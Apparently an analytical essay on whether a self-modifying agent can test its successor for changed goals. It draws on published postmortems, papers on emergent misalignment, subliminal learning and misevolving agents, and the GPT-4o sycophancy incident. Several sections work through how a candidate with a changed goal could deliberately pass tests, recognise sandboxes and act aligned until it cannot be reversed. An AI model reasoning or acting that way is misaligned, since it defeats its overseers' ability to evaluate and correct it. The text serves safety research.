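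Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published two accounts of changes that made its products worse and that its tests failed to stop. In both cases engineers changed the software around the models, and no model modified itself, but the engineers' procedure was much the same as the paperclip agent's.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults from August and September of that year:

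- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August sent more of them the wrong way, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
- A configuration error on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word.
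- Another change in late August exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token. An older workaround had hidden the bug, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and releases them to a small group first. Its evaluations did not show a decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

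The sample-size formula shows roughly how hard the first fault was to detect. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 80% of tasks and every misrouted request fails, which exaggerates the damage. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the success rate falls to 79.4%, and detecting the difference takes nearly 49,000 tasks per version. With 16% misrouted, it falls to 67%, and about 140 tasks per version are enough. An evaluation that ran only on correctly configured servers would miss the fault at either rate. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

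User complaints eventually led Anthropic to discover the faults. The first complaints, in early August, were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only late in the month. It began deploying the fix for the routing fault on 4 September, a month after the fault appeared. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the team did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change. An agent that makes several changes at once would have the same difficulty deciding which one to reverse.

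Once the engineers suspected a particular change, they could easily reverse it. They reversed the change behind the compiler problem for one model after another, including Sonnet 4, even though they had never managed to reproduce the fault on that model.

A second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers the company's coding agent in March and April 2026. It also describes three changes, each of which passed the tests in a different way.

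One change Anthropic released was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company reversed the change four days after releasing it. If the drop was 3 percentage points from a baseline of 80%, detecting it would take about 2,300 tasks per version. But the loss appeared only after Anthropic broadened its tests, so the kind of task may have mattered as much as the number of tasks.

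Another change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a test suite can easily leave out. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

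In the remaining case, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Its tests correctly showed slightly worse results, but the company judged the gain in speed to be worth the loss. Users disagreed, and the company restored the old setting after about five weeks. The tests could not measure whether the extra speed was worth the drop in quality, because that depended on what users wanted.

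### What "zero regressions" means in the Kitchen Loop

Tests can also find no regressions because they are too limited to catch them. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model uses a software product as a customer would, reports what breaks, writes a fix and checks the result. Over more than 285 rounds on two financial software products, the system made at least 1,094 changes to their code, with no regressions detected.

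Roy limits the claim to regressions that the system's own regression test detected, in changes the system itself had merged. That test drew on 10,913 unit tests, 62 demonstration trading strategies and 77 checks on market signals. The suite is large, but in the trading product the system had covered only about half of the 1,800 combinations of features and platforms it was meant to test. Most rounds also used a quick version of the regression test, with one scenario per platform.

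If a test finds no regressions in 1,094 changes, and the changes are independent, then the rate of detectable regressions is unlikely to be above 0.27%, because at that rate the chance of seeing at least one would be about 95%. A rate of 0.27% corresponds to about three regressions in 1,094 changes. If the test detects only half of all regressions, the same record is compatible with about six, and if it detects one in ten, with about thirty.

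Nobody knows the real detection rate, but there are signs that it was sometimes low. One new service passed all 38 of its unit tests but failed every job it accepted. The tests missed this because nobody had started the service and sent it a request. For about twenty rounds, the demonstration strategies ran without an access key they needed, so this part of the regression test couldn't detect damage. The trading product's longest streak without a new bug, rounds 55 to 70, falls within that period. The search for new bugs was a separate step, so the missing key may not explain the streak, but it makes the streak less reassuring.

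Roy also mentions that the language model sometimes silently undid earlier work when resolving conflicts between changes. A person then had to notice the regression and reverse it. These cases are hard to reconcile with a plain reading of "zero regressions", though they may fall outside the narrower definition.

Roy tested the checks in one part of the system, the product that produces market signals, by planting bad signals among the real ones and counting how many the checks rejected. The checks always caught the obvious errors. For more than 70 rounds, they caught only a third of a subtler group, such as true but outdated news. New rules for those patterns then raised the rate to 100%. Planting known faults lets an agent estimate what its tests miss, but only for the kinds of fault somebody has thought to plant.

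### How far the first half of the argument holds

Premise 2 holds well for severe damage to common skills, as the ruined language models show. The Self-Healing Harness also caught many milder regressions. But the premise is much weaker for small losses, rare skills and conditions that exist only outside the sandbox.

Damage that a test misses matters less if it shows up in use before it does much harm, because the agent can still roll back the change. Suppose the paperclip factory handles 10,000 orders a day, and the new planner has lost a skill that one order in 10,000 requires. The planner has about a 90% chance of passing a random 1,000-task test, and in use it will spoil roughly one order a day. If the agent notices the pattern within two weeks and goes back to the old planner, it loses at most about 14 orders.

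If the missing skill is shutting down an overheating machine, the first failure may burn down the factory, and the checkpoint will restore only the planner. Premise 3 therefore holds only if the agent can detect the damage before it causes irreversible harm, a condition the numbered argument leaves out. The agent can write tests in advance for dangers it can foresee, such as fire, and run them in simulation as often as it likes. For other dangers, it can put the new planner in charge of one machine first and extend it to the others gradually, so that an unexpected failure damages one machine rather than the whole factory.

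## Why a copy with changed goals can pass the same tests

A hidden fault in a planner will sooner or later reduce the factory's paperclip output, and the drop will reveal the fault. But a planner with a changed goal may make as many paperclips as before, in the sandbox and for months afterwards. Premise 4 of the numbered argument relies on this possibility, and there are three reasons to accept it. The old and new goals may call for the same actions in every test. Events in the world correct an agent's false beliefs but not its goals. And a candidate with a new goal may realise that it has to pass the tests to achieve it. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so an objection can defeat one without defeating the others.

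### The same actions from different goals

Suppose the original values paperclips of any material. While writing the new planner, it accidentally narrows the goal, so the candidate values only metal paperclips. The sandbox is a replica of the present factory, which bends steel wire and has never made a plastic clip. A year-ahead planner in this sandbox will order the same wire and run the same machines whether it values all paperclips or only metal ones.

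Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the probability that the goal has changed:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | goal changed) / P(result | goal unchanged)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the agent starts with a 2% probability that the goal has changed, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. A candidate with a changed goal and one with the original goal act alike in the sandbox, so every result is equally probable under either hypothesis and the likelihood ratio is 1. Each test therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 2% however many tests the agent runs.

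A larger random suite will eventually include a task that requires a rare skill, but it won't help detect this changed goal, because the sandbox contains no plastic. A single test of another kind would help, in which the agent offers the candidate one metal clip or two plastic ones. Say a candidate with the old goal takes the plastic 95% of the time and one with the narrowed goal takes it 5% of the time, by mistake. If the candidate takes the plastic, the likelihood ratio is 1/19 and the probability of a changed goal falls from 2% to about 0.1%.

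Similarly, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two language models with identical fine-tuning for good behaviour can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand.

The plastic clips are informative only if the candidate chooses well by its own standard. Without that assumption, behaviour reveals far less, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed for attempts to infer what people want from what they do. In their model, a reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which fixes what the agent does in every situation:

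p(R) = π

The observer knows the whole policy π and has to work out the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every behaviour is compatible with every goal, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both p and R, and find that absurd explanations do very well:

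- The agent values nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
- The agent values exactly the actions it takes, and its planner always picks the most valued action.
- The agent dislikes exactly the actions it takes, and its planner always picks the most disliked action.

Each of these programs is only slightly longer than a program for π alone. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because applying p to R yields π. This result assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. A realistic account of a person would probably be longer, since it would have to include the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

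They also show that reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour and an explanation of about the same length. Saying that an agent wants paperclips and plans well is therefore about as simple as saying that it hates paperclips and plans as badly as it can. Watching the agent in more environments does not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same behaviour in all of them.

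Which description is true matters for an agent that will keep modifying itself, even if its behaviour is the same under both. The reversed pair is the system with two cancelling sign errors from the forum discussion. If the next upgrade repairs only the planner, the system will become skilled at avoiding making paperclips. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss upgrades, but it follows from their model that two versions that behave identically today can behave differently after an upgrade that changes p but not R.

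The original knows much more than the observer in this model, because it made the candidate from a copy of itself and knows which lines of code it changed. This is a reason to start at 2% rather than 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. An agent with its own design history has a good source of such assumptions. But a planner upgrade is meant to change how the candidate plans, so the agent's assumptions are least reliable for the part it has just rewritten.

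### Feedback that corrects beliefs but not goals

Late deliveries push a bad forecast back towards the truth, but nothing comparable pushes back a narrowed goal.

The best-known statement of this asymmetry is in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When a system has a wrong belief, Yudkowsky writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". Questions about the environment have close to a single set of right answers, and training pushes a system towards them. Utility functions have no such single answer, because many different ones are stable when an agent reflects on them. A goal can fit the training objective on the cases tested and depart from it elsewhere without producing wrong predictions that would expose the difference.

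Yudkowsky concludes that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that in unfamiliar conditions a system will keep its skills more reliably than the goals its makers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares called this one of the most central technical challenges of alignment.

Yudkowsky was writing mainly about training, in which an outside process adjusts the system. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at Goodfire AI, applies the asymmetry to a system that corrects itself. In its example, flawed training data have taught a model to expect the answer to almost any logarithm problem to begin with a 2. When such an answer makes its simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm go wrong, the model traces the error and repeats the calculation. Another model, trained to be nice, has also picked up a desire to make people psychologically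 dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but no calculation fails because of it. Whether the model removes the desire depends on what else it wants, and it might equally decide to remove its niceness.

The same post illustrates both halves of the asymmetry with examples from people. Adrenaline helps someone who meets a tiger but can hurt their performance in a mathematics exam, so people who want to pass learn to calm themselves. Evolution also gave people a desire for sex, which led to reproduction until they invented condoms. Few people think they ought to correct the resulting mismatch with evolution's "goal".

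*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the general point that an AI repairing itself will use its current idea of what counts as a flaw. If the metal-only planner finds the line in its own code that limits the goal to metal, it will see an accurate statement of what it wants rather than a flaw.

The Goodfire post also suggests that accidents in training damage goals more often than skills. General ability is useful for so many tasks that even a badly built training environment tends to improve it. If engineers meant to train a model on weather data but accidentally used the Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still learn something. A self-modifying agent that trained its candidate in a faulty sandbox might therefore get a more skilled successor with a less accurate goal. This is plausible, but the post supports it with examples,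 not measurements.

Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so good judgement should carry over to new situations more reliably than skill does. His evidence includes the reward models that developers use to train language models on human feedback. A reward model scores the main model's output and is often only a small network, or even a single layer, on top of the much larger model.

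That small layer draws on everything the large model has learned, so good judgement takes more knowledge than the layer's size suggests. Knowing what somebody would approve of is also different from wanting it. The metal-only candidate could predict perfectly which plans the original would like, and that would help it pass. Millidge's argument does suggest, though, that the original may be able to recognise a good result even if it can't produce a good year-ahead plan itself.

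In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano agrees that an AI learns a good model of its environment more robustly than a general habit of being nice. He also agrees that developers won't be forced to solve alignment in time, because they can probably build valuable products without solving it. But he thinks they can learn a great deal about alignment from experiments, and he finds Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalisation too imprecise to support conclusions several steps of inference away.

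Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy for training because people can shape training deliberately, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

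The paperclip agent is much like those breeders, since each version selects the next. But breeders can select only for traits they can observe. They could not breed a liking for plastic clips into animals that had never seen one. So the analogy gives reason for optimism only about goals that the tests reveal.

A narrower form of Yudkowsky's claim seems to hold despite these replies. The world does not restore an agent's old goal by itself, so someone or something has to do it. The developer does this for a system in training. For a self-modifying agent, the original can do it, because it still has the old goal and can compare the candidate's choices with its own.

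### A candidate with a reason to pass

If the agent adds plastic to the sandbox, the metal-only candidate will fail if it acts on its goal there, but it may have a reason not to.

Let A be the value of the future, by the candidate's own goal, if it takes over the factory, and O the value if the original stays. Suppose that acting as the original would wish raises the candidate's chance of adoption from p₀ to p₁, and that it gives up an amount S by not pursuing its own goal during the test. It then does better by passing on purpose if

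(p₁ − p₀) × (A − O) > S.

Suppose the original would make 70 million metal and 30 million plastic clips over the next decade, and the candidate would make 100 million metal ones. Adoption is then worth 30 million metal clips to the candidate. If making plastic clips in the sandbox raises its chance of adoption by just one percentage point, it gains 300,000 metal clips on average. It loses nothing by making them, because the clips in the sandbox are only simulated.

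The candidate can also predict what the original would do, because it had the same goal until the change. If the checkpoint includes the agent's memory, the candidate may remember planning the tests. The original could delete that memory from the copy, but a capable candidate might still infer from its surroundings that it is in a sandbox.

Yudkowsky and his critic largely agree on this point. MIRI's essay warns that an AI which understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive, so nobody can rely on that behaviour to establish facts the AI wants to hide. Christiano writes that, at some level of capability, a very wide range of motivations would lead an AI to perform well in training, because doing so preserves its influence. Both are reasoning about what such an agent would do and don't claim to have observed one.

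Passing the tests could even be slight evidence that a candidate's goal has changed. Suppose a candidate with the old goal passes the gate 80% of the time, because it sometimes makes mistakes or does something the tests didn't anticipate, while a candidate with a changed goal studies what the gate rewards and passes 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of a changed goal from 2% to about 2.4%. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* describes a similar problem with human graders, who may reward a system that tells them what they want to hear over one with the intended values.

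*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, an agent that responds to signs of a test can hide some of its behaviour from any finite set of behavioural tests. Current language models sometimes recognise such signs and adjust their behaviour.

### Accidental changes

The strategic candidate may seem an unlikely result of a programming error. A bug that drops plastic from the definition of a paperclip does not also give the system a plan to deceive the gate. To pass on purpose, a candidate needs a goal that extends beyond the test, an understanding of the gate, and enough foresight to see that passing would serve the goal. Many systems lack at least one of these. For example, a bad rule about file paths, of the kind the Self-Healing Harness tests, has no goal that approval would serve.

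This objection doesn't affect the other two grounds. The metal-only candidate behaves identically in an all-metal sandbox without intending anything, and no late delivery will restore its old goal.

The objection works well against the incentive to pass when the agent is simple, but less well when it is capable. A capable agent already has the foresight it needs, and an accident that changes only its goal leaves that foresight intact. The planner upgrade even supplies some of the foresight. Suppose the tests last a month. A candidate that plans one week ahead ignores everything it could do after adoption, so it has little reason to make plastic clips it doesn't want. A candidate that plans a year ahead also considers what it could do in the eleven months after the tests. An upgrade to competence can therefore give a candidate a reason to hide a mismatch in goals that would otherwise be harmless.

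A candidate can also behave better in tests than in service without trying to. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes strategic dependence on the test from incidental dependence, in which a system has adapted too closely to features of the test and fails when they are missing. The two look the same during the test. Incidental dependence should be easier to remove, because a system that isn't trying to pass won't look for new clues when the tester removes the old ones.

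Christiano adds that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. In its essay, MIRI doubts that this will be enough, because some behaviour may not appear until an AI has a real chance of getting away with it. A self-modifying agent can at least build copies with deliberately altered goals and count how many pass its tests. But as with the bad signals Roy planted in the Kitchen Loop, the count covers only alterations that somebody thought of.

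### Large changes and small ones

A candidate that has come to value staples would soon fill the simulated warehouse with them, so passing the tests does reduce the probability that the goal has changed, up to a point. Let q be the prior probability of a changed goal and h the share of possible changes, weighted by how likely they are, that the tests cannot detect. If the tests catch all the rest, then

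P(goal changed | candidate passed) = qh / (1 − q + qh).

If q is 2%, the result is about 1% when the tests miss half of the likely changes and 0.2% when they miss a tenth. Repeating the same tests does not lower it further. In the metal-only calculation, h is 1 because the only change it covers is one the tests cannot detect.

What the test covers affects h, as well as the size of the change. A test that covers only ordering wire and maintaining machines may miss even the change to staples, because staples and steel paperclips both need wire and working machines. To detect that change, the test has to cover the plan as far as the finished product.

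A change too small for the tests to detect can also matter a great deal later. Suppose the factory adopts the metal-only planner, and after two years a supplier offers material for plastic clips at a tenth of the price of wire. If material is the only cost, the original planner could make ten times as many clips with the same budget. The metal-only planner rejects the offer and, by the original's standard, loses 90% of the possible output. The mismatch between evolution and human desire similarly had little effect until contraception gave people a new option.

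The chance of such an option arising depends on the agent's future. In a factory that will never handle plastic, the narrowed goal does no harm. An agent that keeps becoming more capable will find more ways to reach its goal, and it has less reason to assume that the same ones will remain best under both the old and new goals.

If the candidate hides its goals to pass the tests, a large change is no easier to detect than a small one. A candidate that values only staples gains more from taking over than one that values metal paperclips, so A − O is larger. It also has to suppress more of its preferences in the sandbox, but it loses nothing by doing so if the results there aren't real. The objection from size therefore weakens the case based on matching behaviour but barely affects the case based on deliberate concealment. It also doesn't change the asymmetry in feedback, since a large change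 of goal that got past the tests would still not correct itself.

### Tests built around the original's goal

The original AI knows what it values, so it can build test situations in which an agent with another goal would choose differently. It doesn't have to use the present factory as its sandbox.

Theory supports this approach under favourable conditions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts, and they assume the agent always acts optimally. Each choice the agent makes then rules out the reward functions under which another choice would have been better, and its choices in a new environment rule out others. If the observer can freely set the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a small number of environments is enough to recover the reward function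 as fully as is possible in theory.

Two ambiguities remain. Reward functions that differ only in scale or by a constant, such as (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so this ambiguity is harmless. The other is that an agent indifferent between all outcomes can behave in any way, including as if it preferred some to others.

The paperclip agent could use the method to measure how much the candidate values plastic. It offers the candidate either one plastic clip for certain or one metal clip with probability t. A candidate that chooses well takes the plastic if it values a plastic clip more than t times as much as a metal one. The agent starts with t at one half and adjusts it after each choice, halving the range of possible values. If a plastic clip is worth between zero and one metal clip to the candidate, ten choices locate its value to within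 about a thousandth of a metal clip.

This removes much of the uncertainty in the metal-only example, but only because the agent thought of plastic. Amin and Singh's observer knows every state the agent could be in, whereas the original may not think of bamboo clips or of clips too small to hold paper. A candidate with a new way of describing the factory may also draw distinctions that the original cannot express. Generating new materials at random would cover some of these gaps, but only those that involve material.

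The assumption of optimal choice is also a problem, because a year-ahead planner is supposed to choose differently from a week-ahead one. If the candidate buys a plastic-moulding machine that the original would have refused, it may value plastic more, or it may foresee a shortage of wire. This is again the problem of separating R from p. The original can reduce it by offering choices that need no planning, such as between two clips, with no later consequences. These choices reveal preferences more clearly, but they don't much resemble running a factory, and a strategic candidate can easily recognise them as a test.

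Well-designed tests also provide some of the feedback that the world does not, but only in situations the agent has constructed, and only while it keeps testing. After the agent adopts the copy, a narrowed goal might never be checked again.

Varying the tests helps against a candidate that wants to pass if it makes the tests harder to recognise. Suppose a metal-only candidate recognises each test with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and acts on its own goal when it doesn't. Its chance of passing 50 tests that involve plastic is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If a candidate with the old goal would always pass, passing all 50 lowers the probability of a changed goal from 2% to about 0.01%.

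A careful candidate would avoid that risk. If it couldn't tell whether it was being tested, it could make plastic clips both in the sandbox and in service until it was confident that nobody could restore the original. Until then, the factory would run just as the original wanted, and the likelihood ratio would return to 1.

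## Experiments in which values shifted and capability held

The metal-only planner is imaginary, but engineers regularly change real language models and usually keep the old version for comparison. Some of these changes have altered how a model treats people, or the preferences expressed in its output, while the scores its developers were watching stayed level or improved. Researchers can measure such shifts without settling whether a language model has a final goal.

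### Insecure code and malicious advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o by training it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The resulting model wrote insecure code and also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley's team named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not show this effect.

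Most of the model's answers were still harmless. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected after seeing the results, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong advice about health, law and several other subjects had an effect similar to training on bad code. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

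A model that has become worse at answering questions might also give harmful answers, so these results alone don't show that competence held. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Their capability score is the average of three tests, which cover science questions, mathematics problems and following instructions. For misconduct they used 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out items close to the subject of the training data. They report the change in each behaviour as

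shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For example, if a model's deception rate rises from 60% to 76%, the shift is 0.16/0.40, or 0.4. A shift of 1 would mean the model now misbehaves every time. The results below are averaged over the thirteen datasets.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Capability, change in points | Coherent answers, change in points |
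|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

On these averages, a gate that allowed a loss of up to 2 points on the capability tests would have accepted six of the eight models, five of which had become clearly more deceptive. But in four of those five, the share of coherent answers also fell by at least 11 points, so a coherence check would have rejected those four without any test of values.

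Gemma-4-31B is the clearest example of a shift in values without a loss of competence. Its capability, coherence and most of its other behaviour hardly changed, but its deception rate rose by more than two-fifths of the gap between its original rate and 100%. The exact figure is uncertain because language models did the scoring and Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed at all, but this may be only weak evidence about the strength of its values, because the fine-tuning method probably reached only part of its unusual architecture.

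Schreiber and Goldstein studied when the shift to misalignment happens during training. They saved checkpoints and compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code. They reproduced this shift in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of a 40-step training run, before any significant misalignment appeared. Across all the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill by the last safe checkpoint.

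An agent that watched only its progress on the task would get almost no warning, since the correlation between task progress and the alignment score averaged 0.07. If it also tested each checkpoint's values, it could stop before it became misaligned and lose little of the skill. This worked less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. All twelve models became misaligned, on average about 39% of the way through training, and none could keep 90% of the skill without the misalignment. The alignment test measures something close to bad medical advice, so some of this misalignment may reflect the trained skill.

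### When the standard questions find nothing

The eight questions from the original study, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", have become a common test for emergent misalignment. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, although the shift in discrimination was 0.18.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with an added instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. This time, 25.0% of the answers were misaligned in the model trained on 90% insecure code, and 22.3% in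 the model trained on 20%.

The cue can be unrelated to code. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, matched that of the original GPT-4o.

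Nothing suggests that this model was hiding anything. It resembles the metal-only planner, whose narrowed goal has no effect until somebody offers it plastic. But here the standard questions were supposed to test values, and they still left out the situation that would have revealed the change.

The calculation for rare skills applies here too. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a cue and the model misbehaves on a quarter of those requests. A test of 1,000 random requests has only a 22% chance of producing at least one bad answer. A tester who knows the cue needs only 11 questions containing it for a 95% chance. By comparison, detecting a 2-point drop in competence took about 5,100 tasks per version. The difficulty is in thinking of the right question, since a shift in values like this one is easy to distinguish from luck once the tester asks it.

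### A preference passed on through numbers

Also in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

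Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, the share rose to 50.4% when the question came with the system prompt used in training, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation that introduced the model as Qwen. With no system prompt, the share rose only to 12.9%.

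In a variant whose training prompt introduced the model as ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. Even a tester who asked the right question could have concluded that the model loved wolves, was almost indifferent to them or avoided them, depending on one sentence at the start of the conversation.

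The effect is fragile in other ways. These students were trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. The preference transferred most strongly when the correction was medium-sized, and vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds the condition that the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this by training Qwen on numbers from OLMo, a model from another family. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored cats, the student chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before. With Qwen as the teacher and OLMo as the student, the rate rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%, within the margin of error.

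This condition limits the danger when one company trains its model on another company's output, but it doesn't protect a self-modifying agent. A candidate starts as a copy of the original, so the two share a base when the candidate is trained on the original's output. If the original has picked up an unwanted preference, reading the training data it writes may not reveal it.

The same channel can transmit abilities as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the best students reached 59.8% accuracy at counting letters after training on unrelated data, against a baseline of 27.3%. A letter-counting test would detect that change, but a preference for wolves doesn't affect coding or mathematics scores. The wolf experiments measure only the preference, so they don't show whether the students also lost some competence.

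### Agents that changed themselves

In all these experiments, people chose the training data, often because they expected it to cause problems. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that modified themselves while doing ordinary work.

One of them, SE-Agent, fixes software problems, draws general strategies from its attempts and reads them before starting new tasks. The researchers built it on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B and ran it for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine also used. Then they gave it requests for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it apparently neither refused nor succeeded on about a quarter of the requests.

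The model's weights had not changed, so deleting the strategies would have restored the old behaviour. SWE-bench contains no requests for harmful code, so a gate that used only SWE-bench could not have detected the shift. RedCode-Gen, the safety test that detected it, already existed. Shao and colleagues do not report a coding score alongside the refusal rates, so the result is stronger evidence that the agent's values shifted than that its competence held.

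Another of their experiments used a coding test as an explicit competence gate. A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds redesigning the steps by which an agent writes code, and the researchers chose the design with the best score. In that design, the agent wrote three answers and picked one. The agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the design looked harmless. The step that picked an answer tended to favor the more detailed one, which can do more harm when the request is for malicious software.

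The timing of a test also matters. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that kept a memory of past cases, and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved safely for the first fifty. Before the next test, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. A test at any point in the first fifty rounds would have missed the coming change. Safety declined more gradually, over 200 training steps, in models that trained on tasks they had written themselves.

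Telling SE-Agent to treat its strategies as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%. This suggests that part of the shift came from how the agent interpreted those strategies. Its context was full of advice on solving coding problems, so it may have treated a request for malware as another coding problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release process failed to stop an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

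Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, although OpenAI gives no scores. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it saw that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

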